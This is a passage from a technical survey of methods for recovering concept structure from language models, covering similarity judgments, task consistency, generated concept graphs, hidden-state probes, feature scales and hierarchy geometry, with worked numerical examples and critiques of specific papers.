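Du, Fu and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024). They took 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had already answered about the THINGS objects and put them to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old.

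ChatGPT-3.5 received the names of the objects with short definitions. Its prompt asked "which one in the triplet is the odd-one-out?" and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. Gemini received photographs and had to report the image "least similar to the other two", focusing on the object. The researchers fitted SPoSE to each model's answers and kept 66 dimensions:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
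|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that the coordinates predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated maximum | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects assigned to the right category, out of 18 | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

As in the odd-one-out test described earlier, random guessing would get a third of the choices right, and inconsistent answers keep the maximum accuracy below 100%. Even the models answered inconsistently, although the researchers had set the randomness of their output close to zero.

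Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions for the models to match the human data, so the equal number isn't a discovery. However, predictions stopped improving at around 60 dimensions for both models and people. The dimensions themselves are more informative than their number. Models and people both had dimensions for animals, food and electronics, but only people had dimensions for red, white and black. ChatGPT-3.5 made some finer distinctions than people did, such as between wild animals and livestock.

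A missing dimension shows that a model didn't rely on a feature when judging overall similarity, but the model may still have information about that feature. ChatGPT-3.5 would presumably have described a tomato as red, and Gemini had access to the colours in the images. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt emphasising an attribute such as "red" can bring a model's choices closer to people's. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes a prompt of this type, with an instruction to reason from the perspective of a named dimension before choosing. To learn about a particular feature, it is better to name it in the prompt, as the methods for ranking items along a scale do.

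Studdiford and colleagues asked 77 open-weight models and GPT-5.4 about 128 objects. Their prompt was "Which item is most similar to item_x: item_y or item_z?", followed by an instruction to give only the item's name. Each open model answered 35,000 questions. They measured how much of the variance in human coordinates each model's coordinates could explain, after rotating and scaling them to fit. Training to follow instructions was the best predictor of a close match.

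GPT-5.4 matched human similarity judgments less well than some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks. FastText's fixed word vectors also matched them well, though FastText can't answer questions. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a model has an advanced understanding of the concepts.

### Do different tasks give the same structure?

If a model has one stable representation of "lizard", its feature lists, ratings and triplet choices should all imply similar relations between lizards and other things. Suresh and colleagues tested this by converting the results of each task into coordinates and measuring how much of the variation in the distances from one task the distances from another could explain:

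| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

The human scores are impressive because the data came from different populations. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium listed the features in the early 2000s, and American online workers judged the triplets and rated the pairs about two decades later.

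Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have no "conceptual core" that stays the same from task to task. They argue that a language model computes each word's representation from the surrounding text, so the structure of these representations may change with the task.

However, most of the disagreement comes from the ratings. GPT-3's features and triplets each explained 69–89% of the variation in the human results on every task. Its ratings explained 32% of the variation in human features, 14% in human triplets and 51% in human ratings. GPT-3 may have had reasonable representations of the concepts but been bad at using a seven-point scale. Averaging over ten people also removed much of the noise from the human ratings, whereas GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair once. The gap between 0.72 and 0.96 for features and triplets is harder to explain by poor use of the scale or noisy ratings.

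Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of all three tasks on current models. Studdiford and colleagues used only triplets. Xu and colleagues found that similarities in Llama 3 70B barely changed when they put different examples in the prompt. This counts against the idea that models have no stable structure, but they varied the examples within only one task.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found the opposite pattern for emotions, with models more consistent than people. Its current version compares 72 people in the United States with eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The people and models rated 270 everyday scenarios, each naming one of 15 emotions, on 17 scales such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. In a separate task, they ranked the scales by how well each distinguishes two emotions, such as guilt and shame.

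The researchers then checked whether these rankings agreed with the ratings. If someone says that effort distinguishes two emotions best, their effort ratings for the two should differ more than their other ratings do. The average correlation was 0.55 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most consistent model, and 0.06 for people, which was not significantly different from zero.

Part of the difference could be noise, since each scenario averaged only 3.7 human ratings per scale and the raters agreed only modestly. But when the researchers split the participants into two random groups, the average ratings for each emotion correlated at 0.91 between the groups. People may have little insight into which scales their own ratings depend on.

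The models may also be consistent because they treat each emotion as more uniform than people do. A classifier had an F1 score of 0.63–0.80 when identifying the emotion from the models' ratings and 0.26 when using people's. If a model rates every case of guilt in much the same way, it can easily give a correct account of what sets guilt apart.

The two studies are compatible. Suresh and colleagues compared similarities between objects across three tasks in a much older model, while the emotion study compared ratings with an explicit statement about what distinguishes the emotions. Together, they show that consistency depends on the model, the concepts and the tasks, and that consistent answers aren't necessarily human-like. To claim that a structure belongs to the model and not to the task, a researcher should recover it with at least two tasks and try different wordings of each.

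### Concept graphs from generated text

All of these methods require a list of concepts. *DecompressionLM* (Hong and You, 2026) instead has the model supply the list. It asks for concepts in a field such as US law, without naming any, and generates 8,192 replies of up to 16 or 32 tokens. Each line of a reply counts as a concept and is linked to the next one in the same reply. Merging the replies gives a graph.

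If a researcher samples replies at random, some will be near-duplicates and others will differ between runs. Hong and You used arithmetic decoding, which assigns every possible reply a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with a length equal to its probability. If a reply starts with "contract" with probability 0.6 and "tort" with probability 0.4, replies starting with "contract" occupy the segment from 0 to 0.6 and those starting with "tort" occupy the rest. The model's probabilities for the second token divide each segment further. Any number between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to one reply.

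The numbers come from the Van der Corput sequence, which begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and keeps filling the largest gaps. In the example, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give replies that start with "contract", and 3/4 gives one that starts with "tort". The process has no randomness, so anyone with the same model and settings can reproduce the replies.

This made the results somewhat more stable but didn't find more concepts. With 2,048 replies of up to 16 tokens from Qwen2.5-7B, it produced an average of 164 concepts, compared with 162 for random numbers and 155 for ordinary sampling. Runs with shifted versions of the sequence shared 32% of their combined concepts, while runs with the other methods shared 27–28%. Rewording the prompt changed the concepts even more, leaving an average overlap of 22%.

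The size of the graph is a poor measure of what a model knows. These are the numbers of legal concepts from 8,192 replies of up to 16 tokens, for the original models and for two ways of compressing their weights to 4 bits each:

| Model | Original | AWQ compression | GPTQ compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 384 | 1,052 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,259 | 6,878 | 1,502 |

AWQ compression likely spread Qwen's probability over a wider range of replies, so that legal concepts it had already learned came up more often, since compression can't have added hundreds of new ones. Hong and You therefore describe coverage as a measure of what a model readily produces with a given prompt and decoding method.

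To measure errors, they took 200 concepts from each of 21 models and searched for them in CourtListener, a database of American court decisions. On average, 27.8% didn't appear in any document. The rate was 12.1% for the best models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and 56.8% for the worst, a modified version of Llama 3. The true error rate could be higher, because a phrase can appear in a court decision without being a legal concept, or lower, because a real concept might be worded unusually.

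The method can also introduce errors when it merges near-duplicates. It combines two phrases if changing at most 10% of the characters would turn one into the other. It would therefore merge "interstate commerce regulation" and "intrastate commerce regulation", although the difference matters a great deal in American law.

The links are the weakest part of the graph. A link from "contract" to "tort" means only that the model wrote "tort" after "contract", not that one is a kind of the other or that they are similar. The search of court decisions checked only the concepts, not the links. The method is useful for finding candidate concepts, which the researcher can then study with triplets or hidden states.

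### Do answers match the hidden states?

A model computes its answers from its hidden states, but the answers may reflect only part of what those states contain. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared the two using 2,539 triplets of words that people had judged. For the hidden states, the model's choice was the option with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority of people, for models trained to follow instructions:

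| Model | Hidden states | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma2-9B | 82% | 83% |

Guessing would score 50%, and individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The smallest models answered no better than chance, yet their hidden states scored almost as well as a person. Choosing the best layer for each model gave the hidden states a slight advantage, but that can't explain a gap of more than 30 points. OpenELM, a family of small models, gave almost no answers in the right format, so questioning alone would have found nothing. Bad answers from a small model are therefore weak evidence that it lacks a concept.

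The answers and the hidden states can have equal scores and still differ on many triplets. Both score 79% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but they could differ on up to 42% of the triplets if their errors were on different ones.

Schiekiera and colleagues compared models' answers with their hidden states directly. In the word-choice task described earlier, the average correlation across eight models was 0.43. Free association, in which the model named any five words it associated with a noun, gave a correlation of only 0.18. When a model can answer with any word, two related nouns may share few answers, which leaves less to compare.

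The hidden states of the other seven models were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.74. Together with two older sets of word vectors, they explained 0.569 of the variance in a model's similarities, and adding the model's own answers raised this only to 0.587. The average hidden-state similarities from several open models may therefore be a better estimate of a closed model's structure than its own answers. But the average can't show what is unusual about that model, which is often the reason for studying it. The eight models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

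Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between answers and hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.38 in the multimodal model Qwen2-VL 7B. Both figures may be too low because of how the hidden states were extracted. For Llama, they used the final layer and averaged over all tokens, and both choices have drawbacks described in earlier sections. For Qwen2-VL, they used only the image encoder, not the language model that produces the answers.

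A low correlation can come from a problem with either method. The model's answers may depend on only a small part of the hidden states and reflect that part accurately, while cosine similarity compares the entire hidden states.

Two structures can also correlate highly without one causing the other. To test for causation, Schiekiera and colleagues propose changing specific hidden states and checking whether the model's choices shift as predicted. From outputs alone, a researcher can learn how a model sorts concepts when asked, but not whether it relies on the same structure in other tasks.

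## Recovering feature scales and hierarchies

Once every food has a vector, a researcher can look for structure among the vectors, such as a scale from least to most sweet or a hierarchy that puts "fruit" above "apple". A single direction is enough to define a scale. If $\mathbf{v}$ points from unsweet foods towards sweet ones, the dot product $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ gives the position on the scale of the food with embedding $\mathbf{e}$. The methods differ in how they find $\mathbf{v}$.

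### Directions from labels and seed words

If people have rated the sweetness of a few hundred foods, the weights of a linear probe trained on those ratings give the direction for sweetness. But Kumar and colleagues point out that such ratings are not readily available for most perceptual features.

Seed words require much less data. The researcher picks a few foods that are clearly sweet and a few that clearly aren't, and subtracts one average from the other:

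$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathbf{l}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_p$ are the embeddings of the sweet seeds and $\mathbf{l}_1,\dots,\mathbf{l}_q$ are those of the unsweet seeds. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026), which discusses embeddings as scientific instruments, cites Grand et al. (2022) as evidence that simple projections like this one can recover people's judgments of object features.

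One seed on each side is enough to compute a direction, but it may not be a direction for sweetness. Suppose embeddings have two entries, one for sweetness and one for yellowness. Banana is at (3, 4), strawberry at (3, 0), jam and toffee at (4, 0), spinach at (0, 0) and mustard at (0, 4). The last two columns show the scores for chocolate cake at (4, 0) and lemon at (1, 4):

| Sweet seeds | Unsweet seed | Direction | Cake | Lemon |
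|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Spinach | (3, 4) | 12 | 19 |
| Banana, strawberry, jam, toffee | Spinach | (3.5, 1) | 14 | 7.5 |
| Banana | Mustard | (3, 0) | 12 | 3 |

With banana and spinach as the seeds, lemon ranks as sweeter than chocolate cake because the direction mostly measures yellowness. Adding sweet foods of other colours reduces this effect, and replacing spinach with mustard removes it, since both seeds are then equally yellow. Choosing seeds that vary in irrelevant properties such as colour within each end of the scale, but match on them across the two ends, therefore helps. Leaving out one seed at a time and reranking the foods shows whether any single seed dominates.

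### Embedding a prototype

Kumar and colleagues avoid seeds by embedding a description of a food at the top of the scale, such as "a very sweet food", and using that vector as $\mathbf{v}$. Their dataset covers six tastes, so they need six description embeddings and 590 food embeddings, instead of a question for every pair of foods.

Without further training, the method with Llama 3 8B ordered 53.5% of pairs correctly, averaged over the six tastes, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a plot of the embeddings' two main directions of variation, the descriptions lie in a different region from the foods. One likely reason is that "a very sweet food" describes a kind of food without naming a specific one, and the embedding encodes this along with the sweetness.

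The gap matters because of how the score works. Let the description's embedding be $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ represents sweetness and $\mathbf{g}$ represents being a generic description. A food's score is then

$$\mathbf{e}\cdot(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

If the second term is the same for every food, the ranking doesn't change. Otherwise, foods whose names read like descriptions, such as "whole wheat bread with jam", may move up the ranking for reasons unrelated to taste.

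Kumar and colleagues first tried to close the gap without changing the model. They paired each of 5,670 descriptions with the average embedding of things that fit it, then found the rotation that best maps the descriptions' embeddings onto these averages. This gave an accuracy of only 54.6%.

Fine-tuning worked much better. GPT-4o generated training data for 123 properties, such as "long river" and "loyal dog". Each came with seven examples (Nile, Amazon and so on) and four properties that the examples lack. Three of the four were related, such as "short river", and one made no sense for the examples, such as "small city". The training minimises

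$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{f}_0\cdot\mathbf{c}/T}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4}e^{\mathbf{f}_k\cdot\mathbf{c}/T}}$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the average embedding of the seven examples, $\mathbf{f}_0$ is the embedding of the correct property, $\mathbf{f}_1$ to $\mathbf{f}_4$ are those of the wrong ones, and $T$ is 0.25. If all five dot products are 0.5, the correct property gets a share of 20% and the loss is 1.61. If training raises the correct one to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.3, the share is 65% and the loss is 0.43.

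A second version added a loss for ranking pairs of items correctly, using human ratings of rocks, smells and music but not of food. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Sweetness | Bitterness | Average of six tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, no fine-tuning | 55.6% | 47.1% | 53.5% |
| Prototype, fine-tuned on 123 properties | 77.6% | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| Prototype, fine-tuned on properties and rankings | 77.1% | 60.6% | 72.6% |
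| Pairwise questions, three examples in the prompt | 52.4% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Pairwise questions, fine-tuned on rankings | 79.7% | 62.1% | 68.6% |

Adding the ranking data hardly changed the average, and it made bitterness significantly worse. The simpler version is a sensible default.

The prototype's advantage over pairwise questions is mostly that it needs less computation. The two methods had different training data, and the best model for pairwise questions, Mistral Small 24B, reached 71.9%. GPT-4.1, which was not fine-tuned for the task, did slightly worse than the best prototype result on taste. It was far better at comparing the sizes of objects, with 98.2% against 75.3% for the prototypes, so asking a strong model is the better choice for physical facts like these.

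Llama 3 8B presumably contained most of the necessary information about taste before fine-tuning, since training on 123 properties such as "long river" can't have supplied the sweetness of 590 foods. Accuracy also peaked at around 100–150 properties and fell with more, which fits the idea that the training aligned existing knowledge. The resulting scale is useful for ordering foods, but fine-tuning changes the model, so studying what a particular model represents requires a method that leaves it unchanged, such as a probe or seed words.

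The scores also indicate how much sweeter one food is than another, which a ranking does not. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for sweetness and 0.62 for saltiness but only 0.28 for bitterness. For rocks, it was 0.71 for lightness of colour and 0.01 for roughness. A method that works for one feature may therefore fail completely for another in the same set.

Many errors come from a single word in the name. The scores are too high for the sweetness of "coffee with sugar", the saltiness of "radish with salt" and the fattiness of "broccoli with cream". A test on 500 multiple-choice questions about recipes showed the same weakness. For "a dessert made with brown rice", the option with the closest embedding was a savoury dish of brown rice and mushrooms. Requirements such as "without cranberry sauce" also caused errors. Choosing the option with the closest embedding gave the right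 answer 67.6% of the time, while Llama 3 8B scored 89.4% when asked the questions directly. The dot product evidently does not capture much of what the model can infer about a dish.

### A wellbeing direction from principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) can find a direction without labels or descriptions. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Psychologists used this approach long before language models existed. As *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* recounts, Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales such as cold to warm and big to small. The main components of the ratings were evaluation (how good or bad something is), potency and activity.

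Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a similar good–bad direction in a model. They used a task from the ETHICS benchmark that asks which of two everyday situations is more pleasant for the person in it. The first principal component of the embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 gave the right answer 73.9% of the time, without a special prompt or fine-tuning. BERT Large scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the entire dataset.

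The direction may have been the first component because the texts differ mainly in how pleasant they are. In a varied list of foods, the first component might separate drinks from meals, and sweetness could be the fifth component or spread over several. PCA components have no names and their signs are arbitrary, so a researcher still needs some labelled examples to interpret them. PCA is most useful when researchers choose texts that vary mainly in the feature of interest.

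### Nested State Clouds

Recovering a hierarchy requires comparing concepts of different generality. Bricman's 2022 method, Nested State Clouds, is based on the observation that the state cloud for "fruit" seems to enclose the one for "apple". It takes a set of words, estimates which clouds enclose which, and draws a graph with links from general concepts to specific ones.

Bricman chose about 100 words and collected their occurrences from a corpus of books, with up to 300 characters of text on each side. BERT's last layer supplied the embeddings. The next step summarises each cloud as a conceptor, a matrix that Herbert Jaeger introduced:

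$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

$R$ is the cloud's correlation matrix, the average of $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}$ over its embeddings $\mathbf{x}$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is a positive number called the aperture. $R$ describes a set of directions at right angles to one another and how far the cloud extends along each. The conceptor keeps the directions and converts each extent $r$ to

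$$\frac{r}{r + \alpha^{-2}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, an extent of 4 becomes 0.8, an extent of 1 becomes 0.5 and an extent of 0.1 becomes 0.09. A larger aperture moves all the values towards 1, and a smaller one moves them towards 0. The conceptor is also compact. For a million BERT embeddings, it takes up about a thousandth of the space. (A later section covers how to combine conceptors with AND, OR and NOT.)

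One conceptor encloses another if it extends further in every direction. Mathematically, all the eigenvalues of $C_1 - C_2$ must be positive, where the eigenvalues are the matrix's extents along its own main directions. Real clouds almost never meet this condition exactly, because noise alone will make some of the 768 eigenvalues negative. Bricman therefore averages them:

$$f(C_1, C_2) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i(C_1 - C_2)$$

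where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue. A positive score means that the first concept counts as more general.

The final step uses simulated annealing to search for a graph that includes links with high scores. It starts with no links and repeatedly adds or removes one at random, accepting some changes for the worse early on and becoming stricter later. The search maximises the total score of the links, with penalties for having many links and for departing from three children and one parent per concept.

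In small graphs, the method recovered links such as "fruit" to "apple" and "juice" to "orange juice". In another graph, every link was valid, but "carrot" and "potato" were attached directly to "food", and only "onion" was under "vegetable". With more than a handful of concepts, the results depended heavily on hand-picked settings. For instance, if the penalty for links was too low, the graph had far too many links.

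### Why the score can't detect enclosure

The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to its trace, which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The trace of a difference is the difference of the traces, so

$$f(C_1, C_2) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_1 - C_2)}{d} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_1)}{d} - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_2)}{d}$$

The score therefore compares the total spread of one cloud with that of the other. It doesn't depend on whether the clouds spread in the same directions or whether the concepts are related.

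A case with two dimensions and $\alpha = 1$ shows the problem:

| | First direction | Second direction | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation matrix $R_1$ | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Correlation matrix $R_2$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Conceptor $C_1$ | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Conceptor $C_2$ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| $C_1 - C_2$ | 0.71 | −0.41 | 0.30 |

The score is 0.30/2 = 0.15, so the first concept counts as more general. But each cloud extends further than the other in one direction, so neither encloses the other. Bricman's plot for "vegetable" and "carrot" has the same pattern, with a positive average but many negative eigenvalues.

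The same result explains the misplaced potato. Write $t$ for a concept's trace divided by $d$. A link from "food" to "potato" scores $t_{\text{food}} - t_{\text{potato}}$, and the two links from "food" to "vegetable" and from "vegetable" to "potato" score

$$(t_{\text{food}} - t_{\text{vegetable}}) + (t_{\text{vegetable}} - t_{\text{potato}}) = t_{\text{food}} - t_{\text{potato}}$$

The direct link reaches the same total with one link instead of two, so its penalty is smaller. Bricman suggests reducing the penalty, but "food" would still score higher than "vegetable" as the parent of "potato" as long as "food" has the wider cloud.

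The graph search can't determine which children belong to which parent. Putting "apple" under "fruit" and "carrot" under "vegetable" gives a score of $t_{\text{fruit}} + t_{\text{vegetable}} - t_{\text{apple}} - t_{\text{carrot}}$, and swapping the apple and the carrot gives the same score. The penalties don't distinguish the two graphs either, because they depend only on the numbers of links, children and parents. The correct links in the small graphs are therefore not evidence that the clouds enclose one another.

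The total spread may still be a rough guide to generality, since a general word like "food" occurs in more varied contexts than "potato". But a word with several senses, such as "plant", also has a large spread, so it would look more general than it is.

Testing for enclosure requires looking at the negative eigenvalues separately, not averaging them with the positive ones. Bricman proposes using the ratio of positive to negative eigenvalues instead. Another option is to divide the absolute value of the sum of the negative eigenvalues by the trace of the smaller cloud's conceptor. This would be 0 for perfect enclosure, and in the example it is 0.41/0.59, or 69%. If the idea behind the method is right, it should be much lower for "fruit" and "apple" than for "galaxy" and "apple".

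### Hierarchy as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives a hierarchy's geometry from what a concept vector should do when added to a model. The paper works with the model's output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's output vector with the final hidden state gives that token's score for being next.

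Adding a vector $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ for "animal" to the final hidden state should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", because then it would partly be a vector for "mammal". Adding $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ raises the score of token $y$ by $\boldsymbol{\ell}\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)$, where $\mathbf{g}(y)$ is the token's output vector. The output vectors for "dog" and "eagle" must therefore have the same dot product with $\boldsymbol{\ell}$. With a suitable choice of origin, this dot product is a positive constant for all animals and 0 for everything else.

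This ideal excludes typicality, because an apple would be exactly as much a fruit as a plum or an olive. Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy it only approximately, with members scattered around the constant.

From these conditions, they prove that a general concept's vector is at right angles to whatever separates it from a more specific one:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

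For example, the vectors could be (2, 0, 0) for "animal", (2, 3, 0) for "mammal" and (2, 0, 3) for "bird". The "mammal" and "bird" vectors both contain the "animal" vector, and each adds a different component at right angles to it. The difference between "mammal" and "bird", (0, 3, −3), is also at right angles to "animal". The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, form the corners of a solid shape called a polytope.

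To test this, Park and colleagues used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each category from some of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts that a word's score, divided by the vector's squared length, will be 1 if the word is in the category and 0 if it isn't. Held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. In slides for a talk on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compared the cosine similarities between category vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy, again using shuffled vectors as a control.

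The researchers first whiten the output vectors, which means subtracting their average, as in baseline subtraction, and then rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply to this work, argues that whitening and the large number of dimensions produce the right angles on their own. The same geometry appeared for the opposites joy and sadness, for categories made of random objects, and for a model with random, untrained output vectors.

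The reply illustrates the point with invented concepts. Imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, that whitening has placed at right angles to one another. Call the first three "bleggs", and call a blegg that is token a a "lant". With lengths set as Park and colleagues prescribe, the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three tokens, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the vector for "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The theorem holds although the concepts are meaningless. (The reply uses the sum of the tokens instead of their average, and with the sum this particular relation fails.)

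The relation holds in this example because every lant is also a blegg. If all the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the relation holds for the averages of any list and any longer list that contains it. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles, but random directions in that many dimensions nearly are, with a typical cosine of 0.02. Finding the relation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy, since it largely follows from the researcher's word lists.

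The results on held-out words are better evidence. A vector estimated from some animal words could identify other animal words only if the model's output vectors already group animals together. That shows the model has learned the categories, but not that it represents one category as a kind of another.

Every member of a category also has to be a single token, so "Babe Ruth" can't be included under "baseball player". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses this limit with a linear map from the specific concept's representation at an earlier layer to the general concept's representation at a later layer.

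### Hierarchy from word statistics

A model could acquire hierarchical geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. "Tree" and "plant", for example, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism". They measure this with

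$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The measure is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy.

The main eigenvectors of this matrix approximately determine the embeddings of word2vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed vector. Nava and Wyart prove that if the measure is always positive and falls with distance, the eigenvectors separate the branches of a symmetrical tree in order from broadest to finest.

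Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Suppose the measure is 1 for a word with itself and halves with every step. The largest eigenvalues are then:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|
| 2.64 | No branches (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 1.50 | Plants from animals |
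| 0.75 | Flower from tree |
| 0.75 | Bird from fish |

A larger eigenvalue means that the embeddings vary more in that direction, so the division between plants and animals stands out most. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is equally valid. PCA might return one component that separates flowers and birds from trees and fish, which is an artifact of the calculation even though it looks like a strange concept.

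Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec embeddings across many small trees taken from WordNet, and in Gemma 2B's output vectors. The tests used only single-token words with an unambiguous place in the hierarchy. The results suggest that a language model can have hierarchical geometry without handling "is a kind of" differently from other associations between words.

These components show which concepts belong to the same branch, but not which is more general. The spread of a state cloud may indicate generality but can't identify the branch, so combining the two might work better than using either alone. The spread would first need to be tested on words with one main sense.

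### Concept Trees

The Concept Trees in *MindCraft* (Tian, He et al., 2025) trace the effect of changing one word in a prompt through a model's layers, rather than arranging concepts in a hierarchy. For example, *MindCraft* replaces "powerful" with "powerless" in "You are a powerful leader making decisions".

At each layer, the method takes the last token's value vector from the attention calculation, expresses it in terms of the main directions of that layer's weights, and keeps the ten largest components. The branching layer for a pair of words is the first layer where their resulting vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.9. Repeating this comparison for several words in a prompt gives a tree in which some pairs branch earlier than others.

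The researchers applied the method to six scenarios in Qwen2.5-7B. In a medical prompt, changing "diabetes" to "hypertension" had an effect at an earlier layer than changing "March" to "July". They interpret early branches in the resulting tree as broad distinctions and later branches as finer ones. But diabetes isn't a more general concept than March, and neither is a kind of the other. The tree shows the layer at which each change becomes visible at the end of the prompt, which may reflect how much the changed word matters to the answer.

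In another experiment, adding "2024 or 2025 is extremely important" to a prompt made the two years separate at an earlier layer, which supports this reading. The addition changed how important 2024 was in that prompt without changing its place among kinds of dates. Concept Trees may be useful for finding out which details affect a model's processing, but they don't recover a taxonomy like WordNet's.

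### Relations without a shared direction

Concepts can also be related through their position on a scale, as boiling water is to 100 °C. If models had a single direction for "warmer", it would connect icy water to boiling water as well as 1 °C to 100 °C. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and found that the two sets of concepts are arranged similarly but share hardly any directions.

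They used the method described earlier, subtracting contrasting texts, to extract vectors for 18 water words, such as "frost", "puddle" and "boiling water", and for each whole-degree temperature from −20 to 110 °C. The water texts never gave a temperature in numbers, and the temperature texts never used the water words.

The researchers compared moves, which are differences between two concepts in the same set, such as from icy water to boiling water. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of moves among the water words, did the same for the matching temperatures, and correlated the two lists of distances by rank. Suppose three states of water are at (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 0), and the matching temperatures are at (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3). In both sets, the second move is at right angles to the first, so the arrangements match perfectly, even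 though every move in one set is at right angles to every move in the other.

The real vectors came fairly close to this. At layer 10, the correlation between the arrangements was 0.62. Matching the words with the wrong temperatures gave an average correlation of 0.31, which is above zero because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other however the words are paired. The average cosine between a water move and its matching temperature move was only 0.07.

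The researchers found similar agreement for the metaphors "argument is war", "ideas are food" and "importance is size", although the result for ideas and food was fragile. The main findings also held in two models with 32 billion parameters. The researchers also compared five professions with matching roles, such as doctor and patient or lawyer and client, but only two of the ten pairs of professions clearly agreed. Cowley and colleagues had to specify in advance which concepts correspond, so the method can test a suspected relation but not discover one. They also note that their results don't show whether models use these arrangements. The temperature vectors had only weak effects when added to the model, so they may not represent the temperatures well.

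The most relevant result for building a scale is that even moves within one set had little in common. All of them ran from colder to warmer, but the average cosine was 0.24 between temperature moves and 0.16 between water moves. The researchers suggest that the concepts lie along a curve, in which case a straight line from one end to the other can order the extremes correctly but misplace the concepts between them. A curve is one possible reason that Kumar and colleagues had more trouble with moderately sweet foods than with very sweet ones. A researcher with some labelled items can check for a curve by comparing the direction from low to medium with the direction from medium to high. If the two differ a lot, a scale with a separate direction for each part may order the items better than a single line.

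## Testing whether the result survives a change of wording

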